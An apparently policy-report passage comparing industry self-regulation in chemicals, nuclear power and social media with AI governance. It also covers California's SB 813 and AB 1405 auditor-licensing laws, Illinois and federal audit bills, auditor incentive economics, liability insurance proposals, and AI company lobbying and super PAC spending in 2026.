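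Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning with their neighbours. They assessed their own progress, and the association set no explicit penalty for failure. Lenox explains that a disaster at one plant hurts the whole industry, and all its companies benefit when the industry's reputation improves. A company can therefore join, enjoy the reputation and leave the expensive work to others, and companies with the worst records have the most to gain from joining.

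*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced their pollution faster than other companies. It followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, using a federal register in which plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant's total with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Members were dirtier than non-members to begin with. Everyone's emissions were falling, but members improved no faster than other companies, and by some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

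Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that, between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But when they studied accidents up to 2010, they found that membership cut their likelihood by roughly two-thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

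The industry changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outsiders to verify compliance. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems as well. King believes the study helped bring this about, and in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* he cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also says that successful programmes share certain features, including impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

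It is harder to say how much certification itself achieved. The accident study covers years before and after the change, so its result cannot be attributed to the auditors. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has procedures for controlling pollution, not that its pollution is low. Google's procedural audits of AI developers would have the same limit. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an early Australian study, described the programme's collective-action problems and favoured a tripartite approach over leaving the industry to police itself.

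### Nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere, so that each company's investment depended on the worst operator in the country.

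About every two years, a team from INPO spends a couple of weeks inside each plant. The team includes experienced engineers from other utilities, who watch crews at work. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It has presented the ratings at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a poorly rated plant had to sit among his peers. The utilities' mutual insurance company also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

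Even so, embarrassment was not always enough. INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, but its advice had little effect until the NRC, a public agency, closed the plant. The NRC ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a severe criticism of its management, and its top executives soon left.

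American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 90 per cent in 2002. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. INPO was not responsible for all of this improvement. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulating electricity markets and bringing plants under fewer owners raised output by about 10 per cent. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers can't make the comparison between members and non-members that King and Lenox made for chemicals.

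INPO and the NRC both inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while damage to its reactor vessel developed over several years, but neither caught it. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant reports confidential. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could withhold INPO reports from a public-interest group that had requested them, partly because utilities might otherwise stop sharing them. Confidentiality probably makes engineers more candid. The public could accept it more easily because the NRC stationed its own inspectors at the plants and published their findings.

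### Social media

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* notes. Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The board is more independent than a contractor because Meta cannot take the money back or dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling, but Meta decides whether to refill the trust.

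The board's rulings on individual posts are binding unless following them would break the law, but its policy recommendations only require a public response from Meta. In 2023, for example, the board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, which Meta declined to do.

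By the Oversight Board's own count at the end of 2025, Meta had carried out or reported progress on about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable share for non-binding advice, but the count gives small and large changes equal weight and depends partly on what Meta reports. In its first full year, the board received more than a million appeals and published 20 decisions, overturning Meta in 14. With so few cases, the board can expose a bad rule but cannot correct many of the mistakes made under it.

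The board also depends on Meta for information. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Meta refused to answer seven, including some about whether Facebook's design had amplified his posts. Meta can also change its rules without the board. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and not showing that it had examined their effect on human rights. The board still has some influence, but it had no say in the most important policy change since it was created. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is in a similar position, because it cannot veto changes to the company's safety policy.

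### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Politics played a part in why each of these industries began to regulate itself. Nick Basta, writing in the trade press, mentions the view that chemical companies started Responsible Care to "head off an avalanche of regulation". The legal scholar Aram Gavoor says more generally that companies govern themselves partly to avoid state or federal intervention. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* quotes him and treats this as a point in favor of self-regulation.

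In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett describe a model in which companies first choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to spend time and money organizing and pressing for a law. If they do, the government sets a standard. Companies can avoid the law by cutting pollution just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble.

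Suppose a law would cut pollution by 100 tonnes, each tonne cut is worth $1 million to the people living nearby, and a campaign certain to win the law would cost them $30 million. If companies do nothing, residents will campaign, because winning leaves them $70 million better off. If companies voluntarily cut 70 tonnes, a law would cut only 30 more, worth exactly what the campaign costs, so residents gain nothing by campaigning. Residents are still $70 million better off, and if each tonne costs $600,000 to cut, the companies spend $42 million instead of $60 million.

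In this example, self-regulation leaves nobody worse off than the law would. But how much companies cut depends on the threat of a law. If the bill has only an even chance of passing, cutting the last 60 tonnes is worth an average of $30 million to campaigners, so companies need to cut only 40. If companies instead double the cost of a successful campaign to $60 million, cutting 40 tonnes is again enough. If a campaign costs $100 million, they don't need to cut anything. Companies can therefore lower the standard they have to meet by making laws harder to pass, without breaking any promise.

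The model also assumes that voluntary cuts last. If companies can reverse them once campaigning ends, residents must pay to organize again. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause is an example of that risk, even if avoiding legislation was not the reason for the promise.

Maxwell and his colleagues looked for the effect in American toxic emissions between 1988 and 1992. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. They took this as a sign that the threat of a strict law was more credible there. The pattern fits their theory but does not prove it, since companies in those states may also have been responding to customers, employees or lawsuits.

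Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2010 that the kind of threat also matters. They studied companies that had promised American environmental regulators that they would find and report their own violations. Companies were more likely to keep the promise when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment.

### What AI shares with these industries

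The nuclear industry has the best record of the four, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had the worst in its early years. Both efforts followed well-known accidents and relied on companies' shared reputation. But nuclear operators also had outsiders in their control rooms, an insurer that charged more for a bad rating, and a regulator that could shut down their reactors. Chemical companies that neglected their promises faced nothing comparable from their association.

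AI developers still have only parts of that system. California can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, and the federal government has shown through export controls that it can restrict a model. But no federal agency has the standing authority over models that the NRC has over reactors. An unpredictable threat of federal action may also create the wrong incentive. A utility could prepare for an NRC inspection by running its plant better, but a developer that doesn't know what will provoke the government may find it more useful to build relationships with officials.

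Trouble at one AI company can affect the others, but AI companies have less reason to help one another than nuclear utilities did. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 after the government acted against Anthropic, much as one utility might respond to another's accident. But American utilities in 1979 mostly held local monopolies. A power company in Georgia lost nothing by showing one in Ohio how to run a reactor, and it could not win Ohio's customers if the reactor failed. A frontier developer might give away a valuable method by letting a rival's engineers inspect its work, and it might gain customers from that rival's embarrassment. Peer inspection like INPO's would therefore need inspectors who do not work for competitors, and those are scarce.

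Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that AI companies are most likely to handle a risk well by themselves when they would bear the harm. A developer loses its most valuable asset if someone steals its model, so it has good reason to pay for security. If a stranger uses the model to plan a biological attack, most of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the company. Outside inspectors and penalties would add the most for risks like this, where the harm falls mainly on others.

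The most awkward difference is that outsiders have no set of figures on AI developers comparable to those researchers used to study chemicals and finance. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law made every sizeable plant report its emissions, whether or not it had joined. Christie and Schultz needed only published prices, and Egan and his colleagues used a public register of brokers. A law could start a similar record for AI by requiring all developers to report the same kinds of incidents and safeguard failures in the same form, including those that happen during internal testing.

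Congress could also give AI developers more reason to monitor one another's conduct. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at any American reactor causes damage beyond its owner's insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to object when a competitor cut its tests short. It would work only if developers could see enough of one another's safety work to know when to object. The contributions would also have to be too large for developers to treat as a routine cost, which is how Bennett says some brokerages treat FINRA's fines.

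## Private auditors licensed by the state and paid by the developer

A government that cannot hire enough AI experts could license private firms to inspect developers. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, calls this a "regulatory market". She set out a version for AI with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which compete to find good ways of achieving those outcomes. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, and the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients fall short. American bills usually call such a body an independent verification organization (IVO).

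Unlike Google's FARO, a regulatory market would have several verifiers, and competition is supposed to keep them efficient and up to date. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that supporters' other arguments, about expertise and speed, are ones Google also makes.

The plan suits common harms better than rare ones. For self-driving cars, a state could set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles and let one verifier rely on simulations and another on track tests. After a few years, it could see whose clients' cars crashed more often. The state could not compare verifiers this way for biological weapons, because it hopes never to see an attack. It would have to judge their methods instead, which takes the expertise it lacked in the first place.

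### Dean Ball's voluntary version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose whether to be overseen by a private body authorized by the government. The body would confirm that a developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has carelessly harmed) when customers misused its models. If a swindler used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the swindler but generally not the developer. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would continue to apply.

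Ball proposes that these bodies oversee whole companies, including the models they use only in-house, because developers now adjust their models almost every week. He says his plan contains safeguards against a race to the bottom among verifiers. When he wrote it, he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has turned the idea into model legislation.

Making the scheme voluntary limits how strict it can be. A developer that expects lawsuits over misuse to cost $50 million a year has no financial reason to accept oversight that costs $80 million. Developers that expect the most lawsuits would have the most to gain from joining, much as the dirtiest chemical companies had the most to gain from Responsible Care.

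### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced that text with a plan sponsored by Fathom. Under the plan, California's attorney general would designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications.

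The attorney general would have had little control over the auditors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have had to designate at least one organization and could not have modified its plan. Each organization would have audited its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that it was one of only a handful of groups qualified for the role.

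The liability shield was also much broader than the one Ball had proposed. The committee imagined a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March text, the certificate would have protected both the company and the developer from a claim by the pedestrian's family unless the family could prove intentional misconduct. The committee concluded that the bill would discourage companies from looking for dangers in certified products.

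McNerney agreed to weaken the shield to a rebuttable presumption, and the committee approved the bill 10–0. Under the amended bill, a court would have assumed that the developer had taken due care until the family produced evidence to the contrary, and the fleet's operator would have had no protection. The amendments also specified that certificates applied to particular models and applications, whereas Ball had advised overseeing companies. The bill stalled in another committee on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50.

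When McNerney revived the bill, the new text dropped the presumption and gave the job of designating IVOs to a state commission. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, legislators had given that job to the state's Government Operations Agency instead. The law keeps a little of the earlier legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

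That clause may add little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, had pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a defendant followed good safety standards. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour. The clause refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the result was good, so a family's lawyer would want to ask what the auditor found.

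### Who supported the bill and who fought it

Both business groups and their usual opponents criticized the first version. The Consumer Attorneys, children's advocates and TechEquity Action objected to the shield. TechNet, a trade association, wanted California to rely on established standards organizations and complained that the bill might leave industry underrepresented.

Once the shield was gone, the opposition came from business groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the positions groups had registered by July. TechNet still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could write standards for everything from health care to transport. Supporters included Fathom, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and several groups concerned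 with AI safety and privacy. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is listed as a supporter or opponent, though both publicly backed a stricter audit bill in Illinois.

### What California now licenses

SB 813 works together with AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must register first. An auditor who wants a higher credential can apply under SB 813 to become an IVO, and must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing how to assess them.

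Registered auditors may not check their own earlier work, and they must decline an audit if they have a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An early version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The weaker final version that went to the governor, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore start work for a client within a month of signing a favourable report on it.

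The developer may pay its IVO at market rates, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited. IVOs must also report to the state every year on their own methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found at their clients. Californians may therefore learn how an IVO works but not whether any developer failed.

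Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and Senator McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", but under these laws a company can still assess itself unless another law or a customer demands an outside check.

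There was a practical reason to license auditors before requiring audits. California legislators had repeatedly tried to make AI audits compulsory. An earlier draft of SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and sent the results to the attorney general, but that requirement did not survive. Trade associations argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards or discipline for bad auditors. The new laws begin to supply both, which will make it harder to raise the same objection to future audit requirements.

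Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the main deadlines forward into 2027, according to Mondaq. In it, he also asked for recommendations by mid-November on whether IVOs should verify frontier developers' safety frameworks and work inside the developers' offices.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and in Congress

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year, which California left optional. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor may see everything it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

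The Illinois law mainly requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it, so the audit, like Google's procedural audits, is easy to pass if the framework is undemanding.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would go further. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would have access to staff and unredacted documents, and would judge whether the company had followed the law and whether its safety framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. CAISI, the federal testing office, would license the IVOs and could suspend or revoke their licences. It would also set their conflict-of-interest rules, receive their findings and refer possible violations to the US attorney general. The public would see only aggregate findings, so people would learn less about any one company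 than they would from the Illinois summaries, even though the federal audit would examine more.

In July, the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House with support from both parties. It keeps the requirement to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has chosen a pilot scheme closer to California's approach. It has up to five state-approved IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. AI Frontiers points out that in most of these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier.

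### What it costs an auditor to fail a client

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's safeguards do not work. The auditor hopes to earn $10 million from the developer over the next few years, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will switch auditors if it fails the audit. Failing the developer therefore has an expected cost of $5 million. If the auditor passes the developer, the auditor has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and paying a $20 million penalty, an expected cost of $1 million. An auditor who cared only about money would pass the developer, because the expected cost is $4 million lower.

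SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not change this choice, because the auditor earns the same fee for this year's audit either way. The $10 million at risk is in future contracts, which the client can give to another auditor.

Three other changes would make honesty the cheaper choice, alone or in combination.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of failing the client | Expected cost of passing it | Cheaper choice |
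|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses its auditor | 50% of $10m = $5m | 5% of $20m = $1m | Pass |
| An agency assigns auditors at random | $0 | 5% of $20m = $1m | Fail |
| Back-checks raise the chance of detection to 30% | 50% of $10m = $5m | 30% of $20m = $6m | Fail |
| The penalty rises to $120m | 50% of $10m = $5m | 5% of $120m = $6m | Fail |
| Detection rises to 15% and the penalty to $40m | 50% of $10m = $5m | 15% of $40m = $6m | Fail |

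Random assignment takes away the client's power to punish a strict auditor. In this example, it only has to bring the chance of losing the $10 million below 10 per cent. But a client could regain some of that power by buying other services, such as security consulting, from the same firm.

In a back-check, a second examiner repeats part of the audit without warning. With a $20 million penalty, passing the client costs the auditor more than failing it only if the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent. Without back-checks, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million, which a small auditing firm may not have. If the firm has only $15 million, a 5 per cent chance of losing it all costs $750,000 on average, however large the official penalty. Taking away the firm's licence would hurt more, but a state with only three or four IVOs might be reluctant to lose one.

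Competition among auditors can make false passes harder to deter. When there are more licensed auditors, a developer that fails an audit can more easily switch to another. In the example, if competition raised the auditor's chance of losing a client by failing it from 50 to 80 per cent, failing the client would cost the auditor an expected $8 million, and back-checks would have to catch more than 40 per cent of false passes to deter them. The Senate Judiciary Committee made the same objection to the 2025 bill, warning that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards.

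Most auditors are not this cynical, but the market could still favour lenient ones. If strict auditors keep losing clients, lenient firms will grow even when every auditor believes its own reports.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested similar reforms on real auditors. Their *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

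The experiment covered 473 plants. In 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the auditors' incentives:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the pollution readings soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

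The remaining plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot from smokestacks, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups of plants and reported more honestly only where the new rules applied, so the reform had not merely attracted more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

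The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. But it is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can fail even when the law requires an audit and specifies what the auditor must measure.

The first obstacle to repeating this success with AI is measurement. An engineer in Gujarat could put a probe into a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no instrument measures how much a model would help a terrorist. A second examiner could still repeat a test on the same model, or check whether a developer ran the tests it claimed to have run. Another obstacle is that there are only about five frontier developers, so an auditor assigned to one might earn much of its income from that developer. ARI's proposed cap on how much an examiner may earn from one developer addresses this problem, but examiners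 would need enough other work to stay in business.

Gujarat's plants also knew that the regulator would read the auditors' reports, which probably helps explain why better reports led to less pollution. An AB 1405 report goes to the audited company, so even an honest report might change nothing if the company ignored it. Illinois and the federal draft avoid this problem by giving officials access to the findings.

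### When a good rating has a legal value

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are a cautionary example on a larger scale. Since the 1970s, most of their income has come from the companies whose bonds they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged home loans into securities could shop around for the agency most willing to give the top rating, AAA. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that Moody's had to downgrade 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

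Credit ratings were valuable partly because financial regulations relied on them. Banks and funds could hold some investments only if they were rated highly enough, so an issuer could profit from a good rating even if experienced investors doubted it. A certificate that protects an AI developer in court would have the same kind of value. The stronger the protection, the more a developer would gain from finding a lenient certifier, and the protection in the original version of SB 813 would have made that gain very large.

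In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to many new securities. Congress replaced the proposal with a study, and the SEC never adopted the assignment system. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies, though under closer supervision. A legislature that wants AI auditors to be assigned at random may find it easier to require this from the start than to impose it on an established industry.

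### Insurers in place of auditors

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, proposes replacing the IVO with an insurer. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would assess their risks before setting the premium. The developer would still pay its examiner, but an insurer that overlooked a danger would have to cover the resulting harm with its own capital. The essay's description of SB 813 matches the abandoned version, which included a liability shield, not the law Newsom signed.

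Compulsory insurance can also help when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause and so has too little reason to prevent it, a problem economists call being judgment-proof. Suppose a developer has $2 billion and runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that risk. It would save society an average of $50 million a year, but it would save the developer only $10 million, because the developer can never lose more than its $2 billion. The developer therefore has no financial reason to buy it. If the developer had to insure the full $10 billion, an insurer that understood the safeguard could cut the premium by about $50 million a year, more than the safeguard costs. The largest developers could cover a $10 billion loss themselves, but not the cost of a pandemic.

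Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem called moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can make clients pay part of each loss, charge riskier clients more, carry out inspections, or refuse to cover companies that ignore safety standards. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research.

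Trout prefers a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks that insurers typically exclude. He thinks a broad mandate covering many small risks would be worse, partly because market pressure already gives companies reasons to prevent everyday product failures. He does not expect ordinary insurance to be enough. Ideally, one specialized mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, would cover the few leading developers. Trout would also forbid "pure captives", which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

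Critics can point to insurers' record in other fields. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose work Trout discusses, found cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and conceal information to avoid liability. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw similar lessons for AI from cybersecurity insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). An insurer competing for a developer's business can face much the same temptation as an IVO, at least until a disaster happens.

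Premiums would also be hard to set. Car insurers can use data from millions of accidents, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. If the yearly risk of a $10 billion disaster could be anywhere between 0.1 and 2 per cent, the fair premium is between $10 million and $200 million. With that much uncertainty, an insurer would struggle to notice that a developer had halved its risk, so the developer might spend heavily on safety and receive no discount. Trout replies to this objection, and to the concerns that insurers would become a powerful lobby and that legislators would see insurance as a reason not to regulate.

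Insurance depends on liability as well. If a court would not hold a developer responsible when a criminal misuses its model, the insurer has little to lose from that misuse and little reason to prevent it. Ball's plan would remove this kind of liability for certified companies, so a state could not easily combine it with insurance against misuse. Trout would instead strengthen liability, for example by making developers pay for certain accidents even without proof of fault.

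Compulsory insurance would give an insurer more power than most IVO bills give a verifier, because a developer that was refused cover could not legally operate. If there were many insurers, the developer could apply to another. Under the single mutual that Trout prefers, a company partly owned by the developer's competitors would decide whether the developer could operate.

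## Lobbying and election spending by the companies that propose the rules

AI companies need lawmakers to adopt their plans for their own oversight, and they pay lobbyists to influence those lawmakers. Some companies and executives also pay for election advertising. A company can spend money to get strict rules as well as weak ones, so the sums mean little unless the reader knows what each company asked for.

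### How companies influence AI policy

Much of this influence happens in private, so researchers have had to ask people who see it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. One interviewee worked in Congress and another used to. The others were mostly academics, researchers and think-tank staff, and four of them were from Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

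In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Ten mentioned companies' ties with universities, and nine mentioned their control over information about their own models. Only four considered donations and gifts important, but the large AI super PACs did not exist yet.

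Agenda-setting matters most for companies that write their own rules. One expert thought Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. If lawmakers start from a company's safety framework, they are likely to debate how to enforce it and may never ask whether the government should set the limits. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they know more about them than officials do.

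The counts are only a rough guide because the interviewees were not a random sample and chose from a list of channels that the interviewer showed them. They also reported what they believed companies were doing, not how much effect it had. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines a more visible channel, the written comments that anyone may send to a federal agency. The researchers counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. If companies were trying to overwhelm officials with technical research, we would expect their comments to contain a lot of it. Trade associations cited laws more than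 three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the legal arguments to their associations.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But they measured what commenters cited, not whether agencies followed the advice. A company that can meet officials in person also has less need to persuade them through public comments.

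### Safety research as an argument against binding rules

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies sometimes use safety research to make the case for voluntary rules. A company may claim that its tests are rigorous enough for the public to rely on its safety framework, and also that the science of testing is too new for legislators to write into law. Either claim can be reasonable, but a company that makes both has a reason to prefer voluntary rules however the science develops.

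In 2024, Amodei told California's governor that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to US officials the year before, urging them to help develop better tests. Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final law includes this exemption, with some exceptions.

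Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety methods fail or that the companies are lying. An argument can help a company and still be correct, so it is fairer to check whether the company keeps asking for delay. Amodei stopped doing so in 2026 and called for binding evaluations, even though his company's tests had become less conclusive by then. This is evidence that his earlier argument was not only an excuse.

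### Federal lobbying in 2026

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Older technology companies still spend the most. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, lists $7.1 million for Meta in the first quarter, and Issue One, a campaign-finance reform group, reports nearly $6 million in the second. Together, these figures put Meta's spending over the nine months at about $19 million.

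Reported figures for Google's spending differ. Figures from Tech Oversight and Issue One for its parent company, Alphabet, add up to $9.4 million for the first half of the year. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts Google's spending at about $6.5 million for the same period. The two counts may cover different parts of the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, a record for each company at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that by July Anthropic had already spent more than in all of 2025. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million,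 according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their nine-month totals are therefore about $5.6 million for Anthropic and just under $4 million for OpenAI.

The chipmaker Nvidia has also increased its lobbying. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO) calculated that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent 61 per cent more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier. POGO put their combined spending at about $7.5 million, whereas the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, so the growth is better established than the exact total.

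The filings list topics as well as sums. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and on a bill to make data-centre developers, rather than households, pay for the centres' electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Members of a body like Google's FARO might also need that protection. Companies do not have to state in these filings which side they took, so the spending figures do not show whether a company was trying to strengthen a bill or kill it.

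The totals also leave out influence that costs almost nothing. For example, Zuckerberg reportedly argued against a national AI regulator in a private call to Trump, a kind of access that most citizens couldn't buy.

### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. AI companies and their investors took opposing sides in the 2026 elections.

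| Group | Main AI donors | Early funding | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | $125 million in gifts and pledges in 2025 | One national AI policy instead of separate state laws |
| Public First Action and its allied super PACs | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Stronger safeguards and no broad federal ban on state laws |
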